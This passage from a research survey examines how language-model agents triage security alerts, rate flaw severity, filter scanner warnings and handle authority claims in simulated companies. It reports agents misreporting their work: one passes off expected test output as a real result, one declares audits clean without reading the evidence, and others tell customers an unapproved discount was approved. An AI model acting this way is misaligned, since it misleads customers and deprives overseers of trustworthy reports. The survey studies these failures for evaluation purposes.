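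AIDA also ran on a second scenario, with attacks that included password cracking and data theft. It caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms. This is better evidence that AIDA isn't just reacting to web errors, but 20 alerts is a small sample, and Tsegai and colleagues don't report which rules produced them or how the five other approaches would have done. In the one miss, the Strategist searched for a web address that the scanning program had tried only once. The search returned only the original alert, and all three roles agreed to dismiss it. The Adversary had no access to the Strategist's reasoning, but it relied on the same incomplete search.

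### Is a lone failed web request a miss?

A typical attack alert in the main sample records one request for a page that doesn't exist, which the server refused. On its own, it did no damage and could easily be a typing error. ALERT-BENCH counts its dismissal as a miss because the request was part of a sweep, in which the attacker's program tries many addresses to see what is there. This is fair as a test of investigation, since an agent that looked at the surrounding minutes should have found the sweep. (Three of the 225 attack alerts are identical to harmless log lines except for the time and a process number. AIDA missed all three.)

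The share of attack alerts missed is less fair as a measure of what happens to the company, because an analyst needs only one escalated alert to learn about a sweep. Direct-Prompt escalated 86 of the 126 alerts from the search for hidden directories and 47 of the 94 from the scan of the WordPress site. Overall, it missed 40.4% of attack alerts and AIDA missed 3.1%. But each escalated at least one alert from three of the attack's four phases in this sample, so the gap disappears when counting phases instead of alerts.

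The right count depends on the purpose. A noisy scan gives the agent dozens of chances to detect it, so each dismissal matters little. A careful intruder may trigger only one alert in a week, so an agent that dismisses four in ten is a serious problem. The sample contains almost no attacks by careful intruders.

### Newer models and other benchmarks

GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and is well behind current models. Tsegai and colleagues tested AIDA with five open models. The small Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1's counts on the 300-alert subset, while Llama 3.1 70B reached an F1 of only 0.656. They ran the five simpler approaches only with GPT-4.1, so we don't know how many attacks a leading 2026 model would dismiss using those approaches.

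Other benchmarks suggest that newer models judge alerts well when they are given the evidence. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 135 alerts, each with a file of the network traffic behind it. GPT-5 missed 3 of the 55 real attacks and raised no false alarms on the 80 harmless alerts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed 1 attack and raised 7 false alarms, while the much weaker GPT-4o mini missed 8 and raised 34. The agents had to examine the file with analysis tools but didn't have to decide where to look for evidence, the step at which many ALERT-BENCH investigations failed. Many of the attacks were also easy to notice, such as floods of traffic and password guessing.

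Some models instead mistake harmless activity for attacks. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave models segments of system logs and asked whether they showed an attack. On one set, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116 of 145 harmless segments and GPT-5 flagged 12. Every model detected all five attacks in that set, but the scoring counts an attack as detected if the model flags any segment of it, so a model that flags nearly everything is very unlikely to miss one. The readiness to dismiss evidence of an attack therefore varies with the model, and probably with how the model receives the evidence.

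Newer models are also better at searching. On ExCyTIn-Bench, where agents have to find evidence in 57 log tables, GPT-4.1 scored 0.338, GPT-5.1 scored 0.582 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.606. The newer models should fail to find evidence less often, so they would probably have lower miss rates on ALERT-BENCH. However, this is an inference from a different task, because every ExCyTIn-Bench question concerns a real attack and the agent never has to decide whether there was one.

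The same limit applies to *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026), a test of more recent models by the security company Legion. Agents received an alert from a simulated company and had to give a full account of the attack. With GPT-5.5, they retrieved 89% to 97% of the attack's events, depending on how they organised the work, but only 50% to 66% when the attack was a theft by an employee about to resign. These employees use valid accounts with legitimate access, so no single record looks wrong, and the agent has to notice that the person is downloading far more than usual.

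An alert also helps the agent a great deal just by pointing to a time and a machine. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gave agents a database of Windows logs but no alert. The best of five models, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged an average of 3.8% of the malicious events.

### A limit on what the model may close

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) is the closest counterpart to ALERT-BENCH with newer models. It simulates a large technology company's network and gives Gemini models an alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and some background on the people and machines involved. The models closed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also closed every alert for 31% to 44% of the attacks. These losses are more serious than a similar percentage in ALERT-BENCH, because dismissing a single failed web request doesn't count as a miss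 in Canale's simulation if another alert from the same sweep gets through.

Canale also tried unequal standards of proof, but enforced them in ordinary code. Detectors give each alert a risk score before the model sees it. In the basic version, the model could close an alert if it was at least 70% confident that the alert was harmless. A stricter version required 90% confidence and a risk score below 0.9, which kept about a third of the attacks that the model would otherwise have dismissed. An attacker could still get past it by writing a cover story into the logged data.

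The complete system sends high-risk alerts straight to analysts, bypassing the model, so 80% of the attacks it detects reach a person regardless of the model's output. On three simulated networks, the model, now Gemini 4, reviewed 25 attacks and dismissed none. On three new networks, it dismissed four. The complete system still caught only 61% of the attacks on the first three networks, with 5.8 false alarms a day, and all the misses there occurred before the model's review.

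## Rating severity and filtering false alarms

Sending high-risk alerts straight to a person, as Canale's simulated system does, protects a company only if the risk ratings are right. Security teams rate software flaws on two main kinds of scale. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores a flaw's technical severity from 0 to 10. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) sorts flaws by how soon an organisation should act on them. Language models tend to rate flaws too high on both. But when they filter warnings from a code scanner, they often throw out real flaws along with the false alarms.

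### From "track" to "act"

SSVC asks four questions about a flaw:

- Exploitation: are attackers already using it, is there only a public demonstration, or neither?
- Automation: can an attacker automate the early steps of an attack?
- Technical impact: would the attacker get total control of the software or only partial control?
- Mission and wellbeing: how badly would an attack harm the organisation's work or people's health?

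A decision tree turns the answers into one of four outcomes. "Track" means fixing the flaw in the normal update cycle, and "Track*" adds closer monitoring. "Attend" means telling supervisors and fixing the flaw sooner. "Act" means involving leadership and fixing it as soon as possible.

In *Prompting the Priorities*, Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025) asked four low-cost models these questions about 384 real flaws. They used 12 prompts, ranging from a bare question to worked examples with explanations, and three imaginary employers: a national power company, a supermarket chain and a small-town leisure centre. They ran each combination three times, so each model gave 41,472 answers. An ordinary program then applied the decision tree. The reference answers to the first three questions came from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and the fourth was based on the imaginary employer.

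| Model | Correct | Too high | Too low | No usable rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 22,192 | 7,709 | 5,113 | 6,458 |
| GPT-4o mini | 11,435 | 18,015 | 1,868 | 10,154 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 8,901 | 11,894 | 1,001 | 19,676 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7,755 | 26,590 | 810 | 6,317 |

All four models overrated flaws more often than they underrated them, but they had more chances to overrate. The right outcome was "Track", the lowest one, in 78.7% of cases, so a model could underrate a flaw in only 8,532 cases but could overrate one in 40,284. Claude overrated 66% of the flaws it could have overrated and underrated 9% of those it could have underrated. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek also overrated at a higher rate than they underrated. Gemini, the most accurate of the four, overrated only 19% but underrated 60% of the flaws that needed more than routine tracking. Some models in the RecPlast audit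 similarly downgraded critical assets by giving nearly everything the same rating. A program that always answered "Track" would have been more accurate than all four models but would have missed every urgent flaw.

The employer also had little effect on the models' answers. Claude's answers led to "Act" about 62% of the time for both the power company and the leisure centre, compared with 4.2% for the power company and none for the leisure centre in the reference. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the counts are weak evidence of how often a current model would err.

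### Missing details and worst cases

To score a flaw with CVSS, an assessor answers eight questions, such as whether the attacker needs a login and whether data would leak. A fixed formula turns the answers into a number. Scores below 4.0 are low, and scores of 9.0 or higher are critical.

*Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested eight older models on 240 bug bounty reports, comparing their ratings with the severity score that the researcher and the software maker had agreed on. The best result was 49.6% of reports rated correctly, compared with 39.2% for always answering "medium". Depending on the model and the prompt, 45% to 91% of reports were overrated and 7% to 48% were underrated. When the prompt included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws. These results are better evidence of overrating than the SSVC counts, because half of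 the reports were high or critical, which left plenty of room to underrate.

Feng and colleagues think that the models read "could lead to" as if the outcome had already happened, and fill gaps in a report with the worst case. They add that a high score is easier to justify than a low one because it needs only one plausible line of attack. Justifying a low score means ruling out anything worse, which a report rarely does. This makes sense, though it rests on a close reading of only four reports.

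They also tried Claude Opus 5.5 on four reports. One described a website that let users change an account's email address without entering the password. Opus scored the flaw 6.1, reasoning that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, which the reporter had not claimed. When another model had rearranged the report to separate what the reporter demonstrated from what the reporter claimed, Opus gave it 4.2. It is hard to say which score is better, because the published scores also disagree. The US National Vulnerability Database gave this flaw 3.5, while the researcher and the software maker had agreed on 8.1. The two published scores differed for three of the four reports.

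### Critical scores for flaws that don't exist

A report can also describe a flaw that isn't there. In July 2026, a new GitHub account published more than 50 security advisories, many of them about the database software SQLite. *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026) describes how the security company JFrog checked six of them, which had official severity scores between 7.5 and 9.8. One advisory located the flaw in a function that didn't exist in the stated version. Another cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file with 2,706 lines. When JFrog's researchers compiled the software and ran the supplied demonstrations, nothing crashed.

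JFrog judged 54 of the account's 55 advisories to be fabricated. Before that, the National Vulnerability Database had rated three of the six critical, and according to Berger, CISA had agreed. The software company Red Hat gave one of them the maximum score of 10.0, then lowered it to 7.6, still "high". Hipp (2026), SQLite's lead developer, reported in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* that a random sample had turned up no valid advisories. Coopersmith (2026) wrote in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* that MITRE, which runs the public catalogue of flaws, seemed to have rejected the whole batch.

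JFrog believes that a language model wrote the advisories, partly because a detection tool classed them as machine-written. The tool's result is weak evidence of who wrote them, but the missing functions and lines are strong evidence that they are false. The case shows that a severity column can contain a "critical" for a flaw that doesn't exist. An agent that rates a flaw from the advisory's text would probably repeat the mistake, whereas one that looks up the named function in the source code could catch it. The case doesn't show that models overrate severity, because nothing in these accounts suggests that the official bodies used a language model to set the scores. Hipp mentions that the Linux company SUSE ran many of the advisories through Claude, which called them "fabricated", but doesn't say what information Claude had.

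### Filtering warnings from code scanners

A code scanner searches a program's source for patterns that may be flaws, without running the program. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) gives an example of how this produces false alarms. A program stores a user's input under one name and harmless fixed text under another, then uses the harmless text in a system command. Two scanners didn't distinguish between the two names, so they warned that a user could inject a command.

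The main test used the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java programs, about half of which contain a planted flaw. Between them, four scanners flagged 98.3% of the programs without a flaw. Xiong and Zhang then gave the warnings to three models, each with a plain prompt and in three agent frameworks: Aider, which answers in one round, and OpenHands and SWE-agent, which can open files and run commands over several rounds. They also tested 50 warnings from real Java projects, 31 of which they had judged false and 19 real.

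The last column below follows from the paper's other percentages. Some rows cover slightly fewer than 50 warnings.

| Model | Framework | OWASP: false alarms left (%) | Real projects: false alarms removed (%) | Real projects: real flaws suppressed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Plain prompt | 23.0 | 61 | 26 |
| | Aider | 14.3 | 77 | 21 |
| | OpenHands | 14.9 | 68 | 11 |
| | SWE-agent | 6.3 | 64 | 26 |
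| DeepSeek Chat | Plain prompt | 11.2 | 68 | 58 |
| | Aider | 13.2 | 55 | 11 |
| | OpenHands | 15.8 | 39 | 0 |
| | SWE-agent | 13.1 | 52 | 11 |
| GPT-5 | Plain prompt | 20.4 | 86 | 57 |
| | Aider | 20.3 | 93 | 57 |
| | OpenHands | 16.3 | 93 | 67 |
| | SWE-agent | 14.1 | 89 | 47 |

The paper's summary highlights that agents identified up to 93.3% of the false alarms in real projects. GPT-5 with OpenHands achieved that figure, but it also discarded two thirds of the real flaws. DeepSeek with OpenHands discarded no real flaws but removed only 39% of the false alarms. Each row includes at most 19 real flaws, so a single flaw shifts the last column by at least five percentage points.

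Xiong and Zhang measured suppression on the OWASP programs only for Claude Sonnet 4 with SWE-agent, the combination that left the fewest false alarms. It suppressed 314 of 1,411 real flaws, or 22%, and the rate varied enormously by type:

| Type of flaw | Real flaws suppressed |
|---|---|
| LDAP and XPath injection | 0% |
| Cross-site scripting | 0.4% |
| SQL injection | 1.1% |
| Command injection | 2.4% |
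| Insecure cookie setting | 50.0% |
| Trust boundary violation | 77.1% |
| Weak cryptography | 77.2% |
| Weak hashing | 84.5% |

In the first four rows, a user's input reaches a place where it can do harm, and the agent can trace it there through the code. Weak hashing leaves no such path, so the agent has to know that an algorithm is outdated and decide whether that matters. Xiong and Zhang suggest that it may dismiss these warnings as advice on good practice. The last three types account for about 270 of the 314 suppressed flaws. A company could therefore let the agent filter injection warnings and send the cryptography warnings to a person.

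The same agent did much better on 50 warnings about recent C and C++ code, where it removed 21 of 22 false alarms and suppressed 1 of 28 real findings. Claude removed only 8 of the 22 when given the same files in a single prompt, so searching step by step helped. However, these cases were fairly easy, since at least 12 of the false alarms were about supposedly unused variables, which an agent can check with one search for a later use.

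### Real flaws among many false alarms

*SASTBENCH* (Feiglin and Dar, 2026) is a test with a more realistic mix of real flaws and false alarms. It contains 299 publicly catalogued flaws, all reported after February 2025, and 2,438 presumed false alarms from running a free scanner on the same projects. Feiglin and Dar excluded any warning that was in the same function as a known flaw or of the same type. Nobody checked the remaining warnings one by one, so some may be real flaws.

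The best of 12 configurations was Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt by a researcher who knew security. Its published scores work out to these counts:

| | Agent keeps it | Agent dismisses it |
|---|---|---|
| Real flaw | 174 | 125 |
| Presumed false alarm | 856 | 1,582 |

The main score is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for random answers and 1 for perfect ones:

MCC = (174 × 1,582 − 856 × 125) / √(1,030 × 299 × 2,438 × 1,707) = 0.15

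The four numbers under the root are the totals of the table's rows and columns. Before filtering, 10.9% of the findings were real. 7.3% of those the agent dismissed were also real, so the agent's dismissal is only weak evidence that a finding is safe to ignore.

The benchmark's real flaws and false alarms come from different sources and evidently differ in superficial ways, so a future agent could score well by learning those differences. Feiglin and Dar trained simple statistical classifiers on the text of the entries, without any analysis of the surrounding code, and the best reached an MCC of 0.26 on a held-out quarter of the data. They call this limited success, but it is higher than any agent's score. The language models tested are from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

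### The price of a dismissal

Closing a warning without review makes sense only if

chance that it is real × cost of missing it < cost of reviewing it

*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that reviewing a warning takes 10 to 20 minutes at the Chinese technology company Tencent. At 15 minutes each, a person would need 427 hours to review the 1,707 findings that Gemini dismissed in SASTBENCH, and would find 125 real flaws, or one every 3.4 hours. Most companies would gladly spend that long to find a serious flaw. They could still use the agent's verdicts to decide which warnings to review first.

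In a test on 433 past warnings at Tencent, 328 of which were false, systems that combined a language model with program analysis removed 94% to 98% of the false ones with reportedly high recall. No company seems to have published both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate of such a filter in daily use.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) compares two ways of using a language model to filter 200 warnings about Android drivers, 40 of which were confirmed bugs. In the first, the model makes the final decision, and each of the four models tested missed 11 to 18 of the bugs. In the second, called EVIDENT, the model only writes a small program that sets up the suspect code for testing, and a warning is removed only if a program analyser can then rule the error out. EVIDENT missed no bugs and removed 78 to 102 of the 160 false alarms. The versions in which the model decided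 were still 2.0 to 5.5 points more accurate overall because they removed more false alarms, so choosing a filter by accuracy would favour one that misses more than a quarter of the bugs.

### Changing a transaction to test an explanation

Banks have the same problem with money laundering. Their monitoring systems flag large numbers of payments, and staff decide which alerts to dismiss, watch or escalate. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, compared several systems on synthetic alerts. These are the scores for escalation:

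| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Language model alone | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Statistical model of the payment network | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Language model with retrieved evidence | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| The same with counterfactual checks | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

The retrieved evidence includes bank policies, customer details and similar past cases. It accounts for 18 points of the 21-point difference between the language model alone and the full system.

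A counterfactual check changes a fact that the model gave as its reason and runs the model again. Suppose a bank must report cash deposits above 10,000, and an invented customer makes these transactions:

| Day | Transaction | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cash deposit, north branch | 9,600 |
| 1 | Cash deposit, south branch | 9,400 |
| 2 | Cash deposit, north branch | 9,700 |
| 3 | Transfer to a new account abroad | 28,000 |

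The model escalates the alert because the customer seems to have split 28,700 into three deposits to avoid a report. The check replaces them with a single deposit of 28,700, which the bank would report anyway. The model should now dismiss the alert or at least give another reason for escalating it. If it still writes about split deposits, its explanation isn't based on the data. If it escalates because of the transfer abroad, the transfer may have been the deciding factor in the original case too. Swapping the first two rows should not change the model's response.

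The system also removes evidence that the model cited. With the checks, the model adjusted its answer properly in 76% of these tests, compared with 57% with retrieval alone. But the checks only test whether the model's answers are consistent, so a model that treated every foreign transfer as laundering could pass them. The full system still failed to escalate a quarter of the suspicious alerts, slightly more than the fixed rules did. Torres and colleagues don't name the models they used. Their checking step may also include a scoring model trained on labelled alerts, so the last three points of F1 may not come from the counterfactuals themselves.

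### Why models overrate in some tasks and dismiss in others

The best evidence is about how the information given with a case affects a model's judgement. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave models C and C++ functions to audit, with notes in the style of an automatic analyser. Some notes gave false assurances that a missing safety check was present, and others gave false alarms that an existing check was missing. Compared with true notes about the same operations, false assurances cut one DeepSeek model's detection of real flaws from 75% to 64%. False alarms raised its accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because it looked for the check and found it.

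In seven further models, false assurances also swayed verdicts more than false alarms did, and detection fell by 13 to 19 points in four of them. The "test" tag on `libparse` is one such false assurance. When models verified each note in a separate step, one recovered 12 points, but a second gained less, and its gain could be due to chance.

The wording of the task also matters, but its effect is hard to predict. In SASTBENCH, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 72% of real flaws with the security researcher's prompt, up from 59%, while its precision stayed about the same. For Gemini, the prompt mainly improved precision. A model can also stray from its task. Xiong and Zhang examined 145 harmless programs that DeepSeek had cleared with a plain prompt but reported as flawed when it ran in SWE-agent. The agent had often looked for other problems, such as error messages that reveal too much, instead of judging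 the warning it was given.

Models also differ under identical instructions. Half of the functions in Liu and Gao's study were vulnerable, but without any notes, one DeepSeek configuration called 36% of all functions vulnerable and another called 69%. The mix of cases can hide or exaggerate a model's tendency to overrate or underrate, as it did for Gemini in the SSVC study, where few flaws could be underrated.

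How much the default action matters is mostly conjecture. The alert agents and the RecPlast auditors may both have treated missing evidence as a reason to reject whichever answer needed proof, and a model that rates severity may do the same when it has to justify a low score. EVIDENT fits this idea because it keeps every warning the analyser can't rule out, but it also takes the decision away from the model. A direct test would be to give one model the same warnings twice, once told to keep each warning unless it can show the code is safe, and once told to dismiss it unless it can show a flaw.

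## Roles, status fields and authority in simulated organisations

The misleading notes in Liu and Gao's study came from an imaginary code analyser. In a company, most claims come from colleagues with job titles, and many reach an agent second-hand, as a status field or someone's summary. *EAIR*, by researchers at Microsoft and two universities, tests how agents handle such evidence. It simulates five company workflows in which language models play the staff, with ten models per workflow and 1,158 runs in all. The two workflows most relevant to how agents read evidence are the review of an outage report and a discount request that passes between departments. Each uses a single scenario, so its error rates may not apply to other cases.

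### An outage blamed on a vendor

A payment system goes down for 47 minutes because an internal update cut the number of database connections from 200 to 20. A colleague reports that an outside vendor caused the outage. The agent under test reviews this report, may open up to two records, and then publishes an official cause. The logs contradict the colleague, since the internal errors began about two minutes before the vendor's first one. The false conclusion has the same wording in every run, and what changes is who reports it:

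| Reporter | Runs | Reviewer opened a relevant record | Reviewer blamed the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vice-president with power over the reviewer | 120 | 94 | 24 (20.0%) |
| Senior lawyer | 120 | 111 | 8 (6.7%) |
| Intern | 120 | 117 | 2 (1.7%) |
| Unidentified agent | 120 | 116 | 5 (4.2%) |

Of the 42 reviewers that opened no relevant record, 37 wrongly blamed the vendor, compared with 2 of the 438 that opened one. Among those that opened one, the reporter's rank made little difference. About 18% privately settled on a wrong cause when the vice-president made the claim, and 21% when the intern did. The vice-president's influence therefore seems to have worked mainly by discouraging reviewers from checking, although some may have skipped the check because they already believed the claim. Only 3 of the 480 reviewers published a cause that differed from their private view, so they weren't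 just being polite in public.

The runs with the vice-president also finished fastest and missed the fewest deadlines. A company that judged its agents by how quickly they closed incidents would rate the agents in these runs best.

Four of the ten models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, never took the vice-president's word that the vendor was to blame. Grok 4.20 did so in 8 of 12 runs, DeepSeek's older V3.2 in 6 and its newer V4 Pro in none.

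### Title or power

The vice-president had both a title and control over the reviewer's staffing and performance rating. A follow-up of 48 runs separated the two. These are the numbers of runs with a wrong official cause:

| Reporter | With power over the reviewer | Without power |
|---|---|---|
| Vice-president | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Engineer | 7 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

Power raised the error rate by 25 percentage points for both titles, while runs with the vice-president's title had, if anything, slightly fewer errors. But the experiment was small. Adding power made the answer worse in seven of the 24 matched pairs of runs and better in one, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 7% of the time. The researchers had also chosen two of the three models because those models were easily swayed in the main test. The third, GPT-5.6 Terra, made no errors.

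The reviewers may have skipped the check to avoid career risk, not because they trusted the reporter more than usual. When the reporter has power, opening a restricted record is visible to management and adds to the reviewer's "career risk", and publishing a correction adds more. If reviewers skip the check for this reason, hiding job titles from the agent would do little, and it would be better to make the check compulsory. The researchers made it compulsory for GPT-5.6 Sol and saw no false blame in 20 runs, but that model wasn't in the original test and might not have made the mistake anyway.

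In other experiments, titles sway models even without such power. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, gave three small models wrong hints on medical questions, and the models followed the hints more often when the supposed source had a higher rank. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) found that status had a weaker but still present effect on larger models, including GPT-5.

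The type of title may matter too. In *Belief in Authority* (2026), Choi, Kwon and colleagues had an ordinary agent discuss two pieces of writing with an agent labelled as an authority. They conclude that experts had more influence than people with a formal position, such as a judge or manager. This held for GPT-4o, whose agreement with the authority rose by about 11 points for experts and 6 for formal positions, but not for DeepSeek R1, whose agreement rose by roughly 9 and 10 points.

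People also respond to job titles. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review four short programs and randomly varied the author's stated job level. The engineers rated the same code as worse, less readable and less secure when the author was junior. They left as many comments either way, so the title seems to have changed their opinion of the code more than the effort they put into reviewing it.

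### How an inclination became an approval

In the discount workflow, a customer wants 18% off a renewal. A finance manager says in a meeting that they are personally inclined to support it, but only the pricing committee can approve it, and nobody has asked the committee. Six agents then handle the request, and only the first sees the meeting transcript. One run went like this:

1. The first agent's summary left out that the support was one manager's personal view.
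2. The next agent entered the request in the customer database as "reviewed", although nobody had submitted it for review.
3. The next two documents still mentioned that the discount needed approval.
4. The final email told the customer that the discount was approved. The agent that sent it had earlier noticed that the approval was missing.

The agent's email to the customer misstated whether the discount had been approved or submitted in 38 of 150 runs (25.3%). The agent sent an email in only 100 runs, so 38% of the emails contained this error. Every model made the mistake at least once, from 1 run in 15 for Grok 4.3 to 9 in 15 for DeepSeek V3.2.

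The stage at which an error first appears depends on whether the error is missing uncertainty or a false decision status. The first summary left out the manager's uncertainty in 137 of 146 cases but misstated the decision in only 3. A false decision status most often first appeared in the customer database (41 runs), followed by the second round's summary (15) and the email draft (9). The database's status field has four possible values, and none of them means that one manager likes the idea but the committee hasn't been asked. The agent can explain this in a note, but the note is limited to 200 characters.

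Making the form more detailed didn't help. With four extra fields, 12 of 30 runs ended in a wrong email, compared with 9 of 30 for the standard form, and the agents consulted the approver in fewer runs than under any other condition. The researchers suspect that filled-in approval fields look like proof that a review took place.

The database and the summary disagreed in 50 runs. The agent merging them chose the more definite version in 41 runs and the less definite one in 9, and it never flagged the contradiction. Models in TrustDABench had the same trouble with conflicting rows. Telling the agent to prefer the less definite version lowered the number of wrong emails from 9 to 5 in 30 runs, but this difference could be due to chance, as could the one for the longer form. The workflow still corrected the false status before it reached the customer in 60 of the 96 runs in which one appeared.

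Similar errors appear in traces from outside the simulation. In one trace from a public collection, a coding agent couldn't run a test because a library was missing, so it passed on the output it expected. The planning agent took this for a real result and declared the patch verified. An error can also be present from the start. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), which describes a system for diagnosing faults in heavy vehicles, warns that a reporter's theory can enter the shared description as fact if the reporter words it as an observation. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, found that most of eleven models, mainly small ones, approved risky actions more often when a claim of authorisation lost its "unverified" tag.

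### When only the recorded decision changes

*Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how changing only the decisions recorded on similar past cases affects a model's own decision. The model receives a refund or claims policy, a new request, and three past cases nearly identical to the request, each ending with the recorded decision, "APPROVE" or "DENY". The researchers chose 65 requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had approved on some tries and refused on others.

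One customer had bought a game nine days earlier and played it for three hours, and then an update removed a mode the shop had advertised. The policy guarantees refunds only to customers who have played for less than two hours and leaves other requests to the shop's discretion. DeepSeek refused the refund in all six tries when the past cases were marked "DENY", and granted it in all six when the same cases were marked "APPROVE".

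Over all 65 requests, the model approved these percentages:

| What the past cases deserved | All marked "DENY" | No decision shown | All marked "APPROVE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 5.6 | 33.1 | 44.1 |
| Denial | 28.7 | 59.2 | 73.6 |

Switching the recorded decision therefore changed the approval rate by an average of

((44.1 − 5.6) + (73.6 − 28.7)) / 2 = 41.7 points

The effect was 33 points for GPT-5.6 Luna on the same policies and 31 for Claude Haiku 5.5 on invented ones. Some of this effect is reasonable, since companies keep past decisions partly to treat similar customers alike. But the model's instructions were to apply the written rules to the facts, and approval was highest when the past cases broke the rules and someone had supposedly approved them anyway.

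The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When the cases were shown without their decisions, the model's approval rate was 26 points lower if those cases deserved approval than if they deserved denial. Perhaps the request looked weaker by comparison.

The recorded decision mattered much less when the past cases were not near-copies. With cases from a different request under the same policy, the effect fell to 9 points. The effect was about zero for requests that the model always refused without past cases. So a wrong status in an old record probably matters most for close calls. In security triage, a close call might be an ambiguous alert that closely resembles one an analyst closed by mistake.

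Other kinds of framing also change models' judgements of the same material. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that six models reported fewer flaws in program files, both real and nonexistent, when the prompt firmly described the code as secure. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) reports that models reviewing scientific papers rated papers by senior authors higher, and that such details sometimes turned a rejection into an acceptance. None of these experiments changes only an ownership field, such as the team listed as responsible for a database table.

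### Finding failures in the traces

In *EAIR*, GPT-5.6 Sol also audited 100 traces from the five workflows. It could read the messages, tool calls, policies and documents, but wasn't told which failure each workflow was designed to provoke. That failure had occurred in 44 traces. The auditor reported a problem in all 44 and in 33 of the other 56. If those 33 were all false alarms, only 57% of the flagged traces would have contained a real problem.

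Many of the auditor's apparent false alarms were real problems that the reference answer missed, because it covers only one kind of failure per workflow. In one customer-service trace, for example, it records only whether total compensation exceeded a limit, which it didn't. But an agent that had no means of changing accounts had recorded a price guarantee and other concessions as granted. A later agent listed them as "confirmed still active" just after a search had found no record of them. Another 16 of the 33 traces came from a contract-review workflow whose summary form has no field for the reviewer's identity, so the approver usually couldn't tell who had done the review. The auditor reported a problem in every trace from that workflow.

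It is unclear how many of the extra findings were right. GPT-5 mini judged all 37 to be supported, but it is a weaker model and rejected none, so its approval is little evidence that they were correct. In a later audit of repaired workflows, the researchers themselves examined 30 findings outside the reference answers and judged 28 to be real problems. This is better evidence, though nobody independent has repeated the audit.

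Not every model audited well. Grok 4.20 found only 18 of the 44 failures. Its traces show that it sent commands to inspect the evidence, waited less than a second, and declared the run clean before the output arrived. A reader who saw only the verdict could not tell that it had checked nothing.

The auditor could also consult an interaction graph, which links the agents, tools and documents in the order they interacted. The auditor found all 44 failures with or without the graph, so the test was too easy to show whether a graph improves accuracy. Compared with having no graph, the auditor read 22% less input text with a plain graph and 15% less with one that added labels for authority and permissions.

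### Citations that resolve but prove nothing

Each of the auditor's findings had to cite a step in the trace and quote it exactly, and a program checked the citations before the auditor submitted its report. The citations led to real steps with matching quotations for 80 of 81 findings, compared with only 42 of 87 when the same model wrote free text from a short prompt. The free-text reports still identified all 44 failures and often quoted the traces, but 41 of their findings did not link the evidence to identifiable steps. The required format made the findings much easier to check, but not necessarily more accurate.

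An auditor that wrongly concluded that the company had approved the 18% discount could quote the email to the customer word for word, and the program would accept the citation even though the email was wrong.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) adds a second check. A program compares exact claims, such as an amount of money, with the stored value. For claims that need interpretation, a separate model is given only the claim and the cited passage and judges whether the passage supports the claim. This should catch irrelevant quotations, but the email would probably pass because it says the discount is approved. To catch the error, the auditor would have to trace the claim through the summaries to the meeting transcript, where the manager had only expressed a personal view.

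## Stated confidence and repeated runs

An accurate quotation doesn't prove a finding, and few readers have time to trace every finding back through the records. They need signs of which ones to doubt, such as the agent's stated confidence, whether repeated runs on the same data agree, and whether the agent abstains when the evidence is weak. Models seldom abstained when a table couldn't answer the question. These signs can conflict, since an agent may say it is 60% sure and answer anyway, or give the same answer in every run while calling it a guess.

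### Ten verdicts at 90%

An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that about 90% of the verdicts it gives at 90% confidence are correct. Suppose an agent gives ten verdicts on security warnings, all at 90% confidence, and six are correct. Its accuracy is 30 percentage points below its confidence, so it is over-confident. Ten verdicts are a small sample, but a well-calibrated agent would get six or fewer right only about 1% of the time.

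The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

(6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 4 × (0.9 − 0)²) / 10 = (0.06 + 3.24) / 10 = 0.33

A lower Brier score is better. The stated confidence here scores worse than saying 50% every time, which would score 0.25. Saying 60% every time would score 0.24 and be perfectly calibrated, because six of the ten verdicts were correct. But as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, a constant confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. To separate them, the agent's confidence has to be higher on the six correct verdicts than on the four wrong ones.

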